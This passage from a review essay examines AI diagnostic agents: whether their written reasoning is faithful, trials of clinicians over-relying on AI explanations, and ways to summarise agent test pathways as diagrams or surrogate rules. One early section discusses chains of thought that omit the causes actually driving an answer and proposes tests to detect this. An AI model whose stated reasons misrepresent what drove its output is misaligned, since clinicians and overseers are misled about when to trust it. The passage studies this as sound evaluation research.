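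The dispute is partly about definitions. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include every critical cause, so they call it unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that reversed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava would call the same explanation incomplete, though they explicitly do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Both teams want further checks before anyone relies on a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests may overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

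The distinction matters more for research on how models work than for a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. It is useful in research because an explanation that omits one cause can still contain information about others. But if the suspicion in a referral letter determined the answer and the explanation discusses only the blood results, the doctor will wrongly expect the system to detect when the results don't fit, whatever the fault is called.

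A diagnostic pathway offers some protection here if the hospital saves the model's complete input. The record then includes the referral letter and every test result, so a reader can at least see what might have influenced the diagnosis, and can treat the written reasons as suggestions about which of those items mattered.

### Changing a result partway through

The experiments by Xu and colleagues and in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* all used questions that gave the model every fact from the start. Written reasoning may matter more when a model orders tests. For example, MAI-DxO uses its ranked list of diseases to choose tests, and those tests determine what it learns next. Barez and colleagues also expect reasoning to be more faithful on hard problems that a model can't solve without it.

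SDBench would be well suited to testing this. A tester could stop the run for the woman with the thickened tissue just after the panel orders the IgG4 test, change the normal result of 62 to 400, leave the other results as they were, and let the run continue. If the panel's stated reason was faithful, IgG4-related disease should stay at the top of the list and the next tests should aim to confirm it. Because the model's output varies, the tester would need to repeat both the original and altered versions many times.

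The tester could then keep the true result and edit the panel's notes instead, for example by swapping the first two diseases on the list. If the panel's next tests follow the edited list, the list has some influence on which tests it orders. If the panel keeps ordering tests for the disease it originally favored, something other than the written ranking determines its choices.

The "Instant Answer" version of MAI-DxO diagnoses from a case's opening sentences alone. Running it many times on the same case and comparing its answers with the full panel's would show how often the questions and tests changed the diagnosis.

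The next request would be a better measure of the altered IgG4 result's effect than the panel's final diagnosis. The Gatekeeper works from the original case file, so the biopsy would still point to Erdheim-Chester disease and could lead the panel back to that diagnosis. The panel makes its next request before any such evidence arrives.

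## What clinicians gain or lose when they are shown the steps

A hematologist who reads "hemoglobin, MCV, neutrophils, B12 deficiency" has to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. Useful steps would lead her to accept more of the correct diagnoses and reject more of the wrong ones, while merely persuasive steps would lead her to accept more of both. Experiments on the program can't show which effect the steps have.

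### How accuracy can rise while errors slip through

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI output or letting an AI system make a decision it should not make. One example is a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms.

Average accuracy can hide overreliance. In this invented example, doctors diagnose 100 patients with the help of an agent that is right about 80 of them:

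| Doctors' correct final diagnoses | Shown the diagnosis only | Shown the steps too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent right (80 patients) | 64 | 76 |
| Agent wrong (20 patients) | 12 | 6 |
| All 100 patients | 76 | 82 |

Showing doctors the steps raises accuracy by six points, but they catch half as many of the agent's errors. A study that reported only the accuracy in the bottom row would leave out this loss and support showing the steps.

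The bottom row also depends on how good the agent is. If the agent is right for a share $a$ of patients, and the steps add $g$ to the doctors' accuracy when it is right and subtract $l$ when it is wrong, the overall change is

$$a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

Here $g$ is 0.15 and $l$ is 0.30, so the steps help only if the agent is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the agent were right for 60 percent of patients, the steps would lower the same doctors' accuracy by three percentage points.

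### Biased predictions with and without explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All received AI predictions, and 226 also received image-based explanations.

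With a standard model and explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above their unaided level. With a systematically biased model and no explanations, it fell 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not mitigate the harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which favors verifying AI output over explaining it, gives the drop with explanations as 9.1 points. That is slightly smaller than the drop without them, so the explanations did little to worsen or reduce the harm.

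The result from Jabbour and colleagues is worse for explanations than it may seem, because clinicians still followed the model when its errors came from bias, the kind of error explanations should be best at exposing. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argued that explanations help settle disagreements between a doctor and an AI system, but mostly when the system's errors are systematic, because random errors are much harder to identify.

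The explanations in that study were not sequences of tests or written reasons, and a reader may get more from a sentence than from an image.

### Radiologists who read a model's reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports the closest trial to this section's question. The trial randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans.

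The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who received only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, reading GPT-4's reasoning did not help radiologists catch more of its errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who read its reasoning adopted its diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for those shown only the diagnosis, a rate implied by the published rates and group sizes. Radiologists shown a list of five diagnoses did much worse, adopting its wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases. This may be why Spitzer and colleagues describe the step-by-step group as better at overriding bad advice, but only the comparison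 with the bare diagnosis isolates the effect of the reasoning.

Some of the 7.2 points probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave only the diagnosis, and one extra correct case out of 20 could add up to five points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group was still ahead. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect of the reasoning, though having fewer cases also made an effect harder to detect.

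*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found a similar pattern in people without medical training. High school graduates judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had answered difficult science and mathematics problems correctly, and half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 participants, and one group also read the model's full chain of thought.

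| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists, bare diagnosis | about 89% | about 28% |
| Radiologists, with reasoning | about 92% | about 30% |
| Graduates, answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Graduates, with reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In both studies, readers of the reasoning accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. That is a gain, and neither study shows the increase in overreliance that critics fear. But Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces increase acceptance "regardless of their correctness". This claim fits the group in their study that read arguments written afterwards to defend the answer, which accepted 58.0 percent of the wrong answers, but not the group that read the chain of thought.

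Palod and colleagues had more success with explanations that argued both for and against the answer. Participants accepted 46.9 percent of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, and 67.7 percent of right ones. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a seven-point difference could easily be chance, but the approach suits medicine. A hospital could, for example, show doctors the objections that MAI-DxO writes as "Dr. Challenger".

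### Evidence that looks like support

A pathway is persuasive partly because it shows results that fit the diagnosis. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied something similar in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, answers medical questions and displays the guideline and textbook passages it cites. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering, they read CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

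Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Chanda and colleagues then separated out the decisions in which the advice could make a difference:

| | Physician saw a supporting passage | Physician saw none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

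The average rose by almost 12 points, even though physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. In 15 of those 17 cases, a passage seemed to support CORA's answer.

The lower row is based on very few decisions, and the passages may not have caused the difference. Physicians judged the passages after reading CORA's answer, so those already convinced by the answer might have been more inclined to see support for it. Every physician saw the passages, so the study can't show how many errors physicians would have caught without them. Chanda and colleagues say that settling this would require an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

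Still, they describe a misleading citation as one that is on the right topic but doesn't establish the answer, and that description also fits the two positive antibody tests that most often led the lupus agent to a false diagnosis.

### Who is reading

The effect of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a range of skin diseases. An image classifier made the predictions. Participants saw its prediction alone or with a heat map, similar pictures, or a written explanation from GPT-4V. (GPT-4V was explaining another model's output, so its text was a justification at best.)

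The written explanations had the strongest effect on laypeople, in both directions. When the classifier was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. The classifier was right on ten of every twelve pictures, so on average the written explanations improved accuracy more than the prediction alone. By the formula above, that advantage would disappear if the classifier were right less than about 58 percent of the time, assuming that people reacted in the same way.

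The physicians resisted wrong predictions much better. They also did best with the prediction alone and gained least from the written explanations, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article. Spitzer and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but the tasks were very different, and the radiologists were reading GPT-4's reasoning for its own diagnosis.

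The physicians' resilience may be partly due to the task. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses to abandon.

Other experiments have found doctors easier to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About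 70 percent of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

### The case for validation instead

Before most of these experiments, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods can't show that an individual decision is sound and should not replace rigorous validation. A heat map on a chest X-ray, for instance, shows which region mattered but not why. The doctor has to fill in the reason, and will tend to choose a sensible one.

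Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, extend the argument to chains of thought. They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe how a system reached a wrong answer, and they know of no evidence that such explanations make people more likely to reject the answer. They compare AI with drugs, an analogy from the ethicist Alex John London. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because clinical studies have shown what happens to patients who take them. Lack and colleagues think trust in AI should also rest on clinical studies, and they would discourage developers from showing users a model's reasons.

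The trials mostly support the claim about catching errors, but the recommendation to hide the reasoning goes too far. The radiologists benefited from seeing the reasoning, or at least were not harmed, and hiding it would remove any benefit.

Validation shows how often an AI system is right across a group of patients, just as a drug trial shows how often a treatment works in a group. The doctor still has to decide whether a particular patient is an exception. Amann and colleagues want explanations to help with that decision, so that a doctor who gets a surprising recommendation can check whether the factors behind it make medical sense.

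A pathway can help doctors judge how far to trust a diagnosis, even if it doesn't explain how the agent reached it. A hospital could use the validation data to show, beside each diagnosis, how often the agent was right for earlier patients with the same pathway.

### Objecting before the test

Defenders of stepwise systems also argue that these systems give doctors more control. A classifier lets a doctor disagree only at the end, whereas an agent that requests one test at a time lets her disagree at every step. She can refuse a kidney biopsy, for example, before anyone performs it. She has this control even if the pathway doesn't faithfully explain the agent's decision, but to use it she must be able to recognize a bad request.

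Some evidence suggests that clinicians do object when they can see a system's logic. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians used a system called AICare that showed which measurements drove its predictions. They quickly noticed implausible logic and lost trust in the system. One clinician, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said that AICare's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had "opened up my thinking". But the errors the clinicians caught were ones that looked wrong, and a reasonable request can still belong to a pathway that stops too early, as in the lupus cases.

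Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, come closer to studying how physicians choose tests. Three physicians compared reasoning from OpenAI's o3 with and without visible use of tools such as literature searches and calculators. They preferred the version with tools in 84.1 percent of 315 cases, including 37 of the 42 that asked which test to order. The physicians judged which text was more trustworthy, much like those who gave ratings in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, and did not have to approve or refuse a test. Yan and colleagues also report overreliance, which they counted whenever a physician ranked a wrong answer first. But physicians had to rank three answers in every case, so they had to put a wrong answer first if all three were wrong.

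Seeing advice early also has a drawback. In the dermatology experiments, both laypeople and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones barely mattered. The two findings are compatible if early advice has more influence, whether good or bad. This is a serious problem for a stepwise agent, because it has to give its advice early enough for the doctor to stop a test. One remedy would be to show the doctor the agent's choice only after she has said which test she would order.

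*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized simulation in which the AI system assists doctors during the consultation, when they can still change what happens next. To test the doctors' replies, researchers would have to count the bad requests that doctors stopped and the necessary ones they blocked by mistake.

### A trial of the pathways themselves

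Muyama and colleagues' papers on the anemia and lupus agents report no experiment in which clinicians read the pathways. The physicians in Nori and colleagues' study did not read MAI-DxO's transcripts either, because they were diagnosing the same cases on their own for comparison. The claim that a pathway helps a doctor understand a diagnosis is therefore untested for these systems.

A trial could test this with the existing synthetic patients. Each clinician would judge, say, 20 patients, including four the agent had misdiagnosed. For half the patients, the clinician would see the agent's diagnosis and the test results in a plain table. For the other half, the results would appear as a pathway, in the order the agent requested them. Both formats must contain the same results, because otherwise the pathway might help only by giving more information about the patient. Different clinicians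 would see a given patient in different formats, and a further group would work without the agent's advice.

Most of the wrong pathways should be the agent's own, such as the two-test lupus diagnoses or the missed cases of hemolytic anemia. Planted errors allow more control but may be easier to spot. Pairing some correct diagnoses with faulty steps would also help. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small version of this, in which researchers kept the AI system's recommended dose but shuffled the reasons beside it, without telling the clinicians. If doctors accept a diagnosis just as readily with the wrong steps, they are not using the steps to check it.

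The main score would be the share of wrong diagnoses that clinicians rejected, reported next to the share of correct ones they accepted. To detect a rise from 60 to 75 percent in the share of wrong diagnoses rejected, the trial would need about 150 judgments of wrong diagnoses in each format, or roughly 75 clinicians. Chanda and colleagues had 48 comparable decisions in all.

In a second version of the trial, the AI would pause before each test request and let the clinician approve it, replace it or stop. Synthetic patients make this practical because the dataset already contains a result for whichever test the clinician chooses instead.

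## Combining many pathways into one diagram or decision rule

One patient's pathway doesn't show what the agent would have done if a result had been different. The pathways of several hundred patients show much of this, because some of those patients did have different results. This is the best reason for merging pathways, even if the merged diagram doesn't resemble a guideline. But every way of merging loses some information, and the simplest way can produce figures that don't apply to any patient.

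### From lists of tests to a flow diagram

Muyama, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Guidance to Differential Anemia Diagnosis with Real-World Data*, set out the first half of the procedure as a short algorithm. The second half is what any flow diagram of this kind requires:

1. Give the trained agent a test patient with every value hidden, and record each action until it names a diagnosis.
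2. Repeat this for every test patient, which produces one list of actions per patient.
3. Group the lists by the diagnosis the agent gave.
4. Count how many patients went from each action to the next, for example from MCV to ferritin.
5. Draw each action as a node and each transition as a band whose width is proportional to the count.

The result is a Sankey diagram. Each band's support is the number of patients whose pathway includes that transition. Muyama and colleagues also put interactive versions online that show the support of every node and band and the mean, lowest and highest value of each test.

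Comparing those value ranges can narrow down the agent's cutoff, which is impossible with a single pathway. If every patient who went from MCV to ferritin had an MCV below 79.6, and everyone who went from MCV to a reticulocyte count had an MCV above 80.3, the agent's cutoff for these patients lies somewhere between the two figures. If the ranges overlap, some other result must also be affecting the choice.

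### The merged ferritin node

In an invented example, 100 patients all have a ferritin test. Forty have it directly after MCV, and sixty have it after C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation.

| Test just before ferritin | Patients | Patients with iron deficiency | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCV | 40 | 35 | 87.5% |
| CRP | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Both routes merged | 100 | 41 | 41% |

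If the diagram has one node for ferritin, 41 percent of the patients who pass through it have iron deficiency. That figure is correct for the node and badly wrong for both groups. A doctor whose patient came by way of MCV would underestimate the probability by half, and one whose patient came by way of CRP would overestimate it by a factor of four. The merged figure is only a weighted average,

$$0.4 \times 87.5\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 41\%$$

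so it also changes when the weights change. If 80 of the 100 patients had come by way of MCV, the node would read 72 percent, although nothing about either group would be different.

The value statistics have the same problem. In the synthetic anemia data, ferritin averages 49 in patients with iron deficiency and 269 in those with anemia of chronic disease. A node with 41 iron-deficient patients and 59 with anemia of chronic disease would average about 178, well above the values of most of the iron-deficient patients and below those of most of the others.

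The cause is step 4, which counts pairs of neighboring actions without recording what came before them. Statisticians call this the Markov assumption, meaning that what happens next depends only on where the patient is now. *CPViz*, a paper on a tool for displaying clinical pathways, warns that networks built on this assumption often fail to capture real trajectories. A reader can follow one band into a node and another out of it, tracing a route that no patient took.

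Muyama and colleagues color their bands by final diagnosis, which partly solves the problem. In the example, the band from MCV to ferritin would be 35 parts one color and five parts another, so a reader could work out the 87.5 percent. But the colors show only one step of history. If the two groups had split earlier and then both had an MCV test just before ferritin, their colors would mix again.

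### Diagrams sorted by diagnosis

Grouping the pathways by diagnosis causes a different misreading. One of the published anemia diagrams covers only anemia of chronic disease and aplastic anemia, and another covers only three of the eight possible diagnoses. A similar diagram for iron deficiency alone would contain 41 of the 100 invented patients, 35 arriving from MCV and six from CRP. It would not show that 54 other patients also came through CRP but had a different diagnosis.

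Such a diagram shows which route the iron-deficient patients took. A doctor in the middle of a work-up instead needs to know how likely iron deficiency is in a patient who has taken a given route. Estimating that requires data on all the patients who took the route, whatever their diagnosis.

The groups are also based on the agent's diagnosis, right or wrong, so its mistakes appear in the diagram as ordinary pathways. The clearest example is the lupus agent that took a shortcut by diagnosing the disease after only two positive tests, for antinuclear antibodies and anti-dsDNA. Because the agent always acts the same way in the same state, it must give every patient with both antibodies the diagnosis at that point.

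About half of the agent's lupus diagnoses came by the shortcut. Muyama and colleagues assigned anti-dsDNA antibodies to 35 percent of the patients who had antinuclear antibodies, or about 3,500 of the 14,000 test patients, and the agent diagnosed lupus in roughly 7,000. In a diagram of all its lupus pathways, the shortcut would therefore be the widest band. At least nine in ten of the patients diagnosed this way do have lupus, since the agent made at most 350 false lupus diagnoses in total. But anyone who read the widest band as the recommended route would learn a rule that contradicts the criteria used to label the data.

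### Keeping each history separate

A prefix tree avoids merging different pathways into one node, because two patients share a node only if all their earlier steps were the same. For example, "ferritin after MCV" and "ferritin after MCV and CRP" are separate nodes with separate counts. The tree needs test results, grouped into ranges such as low, normal and high, as well as test names. Otherwise it would still combine patients whom the agent had good reason to treat differently.

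Grouping patients by test history produces small groups. If every test has three ranges, there are up to 27 histories after three tests. The Paris hospital study had 114 test patients, or about four per history. Percentages based on so few patients are very imprecise. In the invented example, 35 of 40 patients gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 74 to 95 percent. Four of five patients gives 38 to 96 percent.

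A higher-order network, as used in *CPViz*, is a compromise between one node per test and one node per history, because each node stands for a short run of steps. Two steps of history would be enough to separate the two ferritin groups.

A more exact solution for the anemia agent would be to merge only patients who have the same results so far. This is safe because the agent's state doesn't record the order of the results. The diagram would have fewer nodes than a prefix tree without mixing patients whom the agent can tell apart, though the results would still have to be sorted into ranges.

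Another option is to summarize the patient's history. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) compares ways of representing that history in readable models of doctors' decisions, on four tasks that included rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. A few simple aggregates of past data, combined with the most recent information, worked about as well as history summaries learned by neural networks. This suggests a merged diagram may not need the full history, but someone has to check which parts matter for each disease.

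### Rare patients disappear first

Long pathways make diagrams crowded, so designers leave most pathways out. For lupus, Muyama and colleagues drew the three most common pathways for each diagnosis. For the hospital patients, they drew only the most common pathway for each diagnosis that a model gave.

Keeping only the most common pathways conflicts with the purpose of the method. The team wants merged pathways to summarize the options for uncommon patients whom guidelines overlook, and this rule removes those patients first. An elderly patient with two diseases, for example, is likely to need an unusual series of tests, which has low support almost by definition.

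For the hospital data, some diagrams had no pathway for certain diagnoses. The dataset contained 226 patients with sickle cell anemia but only 11 with anemia of chronic disease and 16 with unspecified anemia. The last two had one patient each in the test group. Two of the models never diagnosed anemia of chronic disease, so their diagrams have no pathway for it. The expert-defined tree and the agent trained on synthetic patients have none for unspecified anemia. The expert-defined tree also has no pathway for sickle cell anemia, the second most common diagnosis in the data. Muyama and colleagues took this omission as a sign that the tree needs revision.

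It would be better to choose the patients first, for example everyone over 80 with kidney disease, and then draw all of their pathways with the number of patients on each. If some pathways still have to be left out, grouping them in a band labelled "other routes" would at least show how many patients followed them.

Low support makes it hard to know both what the agent does with unusual patients and whether it is right about them. Researchers can learn what it does by inventing thousands of records with the combination of interest and running the agent on all of them in seconds. Checking whether it is right requires real cases with confirmed diagnoses, which no number of invented records can replace.

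### Diagrams of what clinicians did

Researchers drew pathways from hospital records long before anyone trained an agent to produce them. This work, much of it called process mining, looks for common sequences in the recorded events of patients' care. In *Paving the COWpath*, Zhang, Padman and Patel (2015) used Markov chains to learn and display clinical pathways from electronic health records. *Innovations in chronic care delivery using data driven clinical pathways* describes similar work on 664 patients with chronic kidney disease and other conditions.

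The two kinds of diagram can look alike, but a mined pathway shows what clinicians did, including their habits, their delays and their use of whatever equipment was free that day, while an agent's pathway shows what a program requested from a stored record. Nobody carried out the tests in the agent's order. A support of 200 in an agent's diagram means that the program made the same choices for 200 records, whereas in a mined diagram it means that 200 people went through that route, and a researcher can investigate what happened to them.

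Mining has practical difficulties that an agent avoids. Muyama and colleagues point out that mining usually requires each patient's sequence of events, but hospital records may give overlapping, delayed or unreliable times. The agent creates its own order, so it doesn't need these times. Mined diagrams are also usually messy, and *Incorporating Topic Assignment Constraint and Topic Correlation Limitation into Clinical Goal Discovering* describes them as "spaghetti-like", with huge numbers of nodes and edges.

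An agent's diagram is tidier partly because the agent has only a few actions and always makes the same choice in the same state, so the tidiness is not evidence that the agent has found the underlying order in medical practice.

Neither kind is a clinical pathway as hospitals use the term. According to *Building Data-Driven Pathways From Routinely Collected Hospital Data*, multidisciplinary teams develop clinical pathways from the literature, operational research and patient involvement.

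### Fitting a readable rule to the agent

Instead of merging pathways, researchers can fit a readable model to the agent's choices. Such a surrogate rule is often a decision tree. It has the branches and cutoffs that a list of tests lacks, and it gives an answer for every possible patient, including those with no pathway in the test group. (The learned trees in the earlier accuracy comparisons were not surrogates, because Muyama and colleagues fitted them to the patients' diagnoses and not to the agent's choices.)

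Fidelity is how often the surrogate $\hat\pi$ does the same thing as the original policy $\pi$. Over $n$ states,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A high figure for single actions can conceal a much lower one for whole pathways. If a rule matches 95 percent of the agent's actions and the mismatches are independent, it reproduces about 79 percent of pathways with 4.6 steps, the average for the anemia agent. For the 14.4 steps of the more selective of the two most accurate lupus agents, the figure falls to 48 percent.

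VIPER is the best-known way to extract a tree from a reinforcement learning agent. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) tested it on games and simulated control tasks. In the first round, the trained network acts, and the program stores each state with the action the network took and fits a tree to these examples. In each later round, the tree acts, and the program records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached. It then adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. Letting the tree act is important because one wrong move can lead to states that the network would never have entered, and the tree has to learn what to do there too.

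VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake would lose more reward. Bastani and colleagues proved that without such weights, the rate at which a policy matches the best policy's actions can be higher for the worse of two policies. Their example is a corridor with a large prize just off the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The best policy walks left and turns off at the correct step. With a time limit of 30 steps, the paper's formulas give a match rate of about 97 percent for a policy that always walks left, which misses only the turn but wins nothing. The match rate is about 3 percent for a policy that always walks right, even though it wins nearly as much as the best policy.

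In diagnosis, too, a rule can copy the agent's first four requests, then name the wrong disease, and still match four of the agent's five actions.

VIPER's weight is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst, which would probably help very little for the anemia agent. In almost every state, some action has a value of about −1, because the agent could repeat a request or name a disease that the patient clearly doesn't have. The best action usually has a value of nearly +1, so the weight would be close to 2 almost everywhere. The gap between the two best actions would be more informative. In the earlier example of two agents choosing between ferritin and CRP, that gap was 0.01 for one and 0.39 for the other, so a surrogate that picked the wrong test would do far more damage in the second case.

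### How large the trees are, and a flaw in one of them

| Task | Nodes in the extracted tree | Score of the tree | Score of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 (the maximum) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (the maximum) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (the maximum) | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

These scores measure performance, not fidelity to the network. A tree that won every game of Pong with different moves from the network's would still be a poor explanation of how the network plays.

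Few people could read a tree with 769 nodes. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could check, and for that purpose 769 nodes was a large improvement on the 7,967 that an older method, DAGGER, needed for the same score. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can look up the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action but cannot work through a deep tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

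The tree for simplified Pong also had a flaw. It played perfectly in 50 test games, but a program that checked every possible starting position found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this flaw. Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one branch, then proved that it would never lose.

In medicine, a program could run such a check on every branch of a lupus tree and list those that end in a lupus diagnosis with fewer than ten points. This would expose the two-test shortcut without testing the tree on any patients. However, the proof would apply only to the tree, not to the network behind it, so to benefit, a hospital would have to use the tree itself to make diagnoses. The hospital would then need to know only how accurate the tree is, not how closely it matches the network.

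### Rules learned from doctors' decisions

Other readable models imitate clinicians instead of an agent. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) fitted decision trees that change as information about a patient accumulates. One predicted whether doctors would order a brain scan at each visit, using records of 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Another predicted antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 patients in intensive care. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decision process on a scale out of ten.

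| Model | Clinicians' score | Match with doctors, scans | Match with doctors, antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple tree without patient history | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The match is the probability that the model scores a random case in which the doctor acted higher than one in which the doctor did not, so 0.5 is chance. The tree that clinicians found easiest to understand predicted what doctors did little or no better than chance. POETREE lost only one point for readability and matched doctors slightly better than the neural network did, but its match of 0.62 is still weak. Either the trees miss much of what guides these decisions, or the doctors do not follow a consistent rule.

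This ambiguity affects one of the proposed uses. Pace and colleagues flag visits at which the tree predicted a scan with 90 percent confidence but the doctor did not order one. They suggest that some of these visits, which make up 8.4 percent of the total, may be lapses in care. But a well-calibrated model should be wrong on one in ten predictions made with 90 percent confidence, so many of these cases may be ordinary model errors.

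The branches a reader sees can also be simpler than the ones the model uses. Each POETREE branch combines several measurements, and to make it readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the measurement with the largest weight. The simplified tree needs its own fidelity score, measured against the full tree.

A simpler form still is the decision list, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits the patient applies. *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes* (2015) describes how statisticians use such lists to express treatment plans. Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, added the cost of tests and treatments. From about 60,000 asthma records, their method produced six rules for choosing between quick-relief and long-term drugs. The most expensive test, in which the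 patient inhales methacholine to see whether the airways tighten, appears only near the end of the list, so only 8.2 percent of patients need it.

The method searches for the list with the best outcomes at the lowest cost, rather than imitating doctors. Its list scored 74.4 for outcomes, compared with 68.3 for the doctors' own choices. Part of that advantage depends on a prediction model, because nobody knows how a patient would have fared with a treatment the doctor did not give.

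Decision lists can be misread in much the same way as the merged node. The fifth asthma rule assigns long-term drugs to patients with chest pain, earlier respiratory problems and a positive methacholine test, but only if they did not fit any of the first four rules. Read on its own, it looks like a general recommendation.

Readable rules do not help rare patients either. Lakkaraju and Rudin built their rules only from combinations of characteristics that are common in the data. Pace and colleagues cut branches that few patients would reach. Matsson proposes new treatment policies that choose only among the most common treatments for each type of patient, because records contain too little evidence to evaluate others. These choices are sensible, but they exclude the unusual cases that learned pathways were supposed to help. Matsson also suggests using a small set of typical cases to explain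 where two policies differ. This idea may be easier to adapt, since a researcher could add a few rare cases by hand.

### Merging the pathways of language models

Pathways from language models are harder to merge at every stage. The anemia agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, so two requests for ferritin are always the same action. A language model may write "ferritin", "iron studies" or "ferritin and transferrin saturation", and somebody has to decide whether these are one node or three in the resulting diagram.

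A fork in the diagram may also be random. The anemia agent sends two patients in different directions only if their results differ, but a language model can do so by chance. If 50 of 100 patients with abdominal pain go to an ultrasound and 50 to a CT scan, the model may have separated them by their symptoms or chosen almost at random. Running the model 20 times on each patient would show which. If the same patient gets an ultrasound in ten runs and a CT scan in the other ten, the fork is random.

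The randomness also limits how closely any surrogate rule can match the model. If the model, given the same text, requests ferritin 70 percent of the time and CRP 30 percent of the time, a fixed rule can match at most 70 percent of its requests for that text.

Nori and colleagues combined several MAI-DxO panels on the same case to produce one diagnosis. The panels' diagnoses can be put to a vote even if the panels took different routes. To merge the routes, a researcher would have to map each request to a standard list of tests, run the system many times on every patient, and keep the requests in order, since a language model's earlier text can affect what it does next.

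### Different models, different pathways

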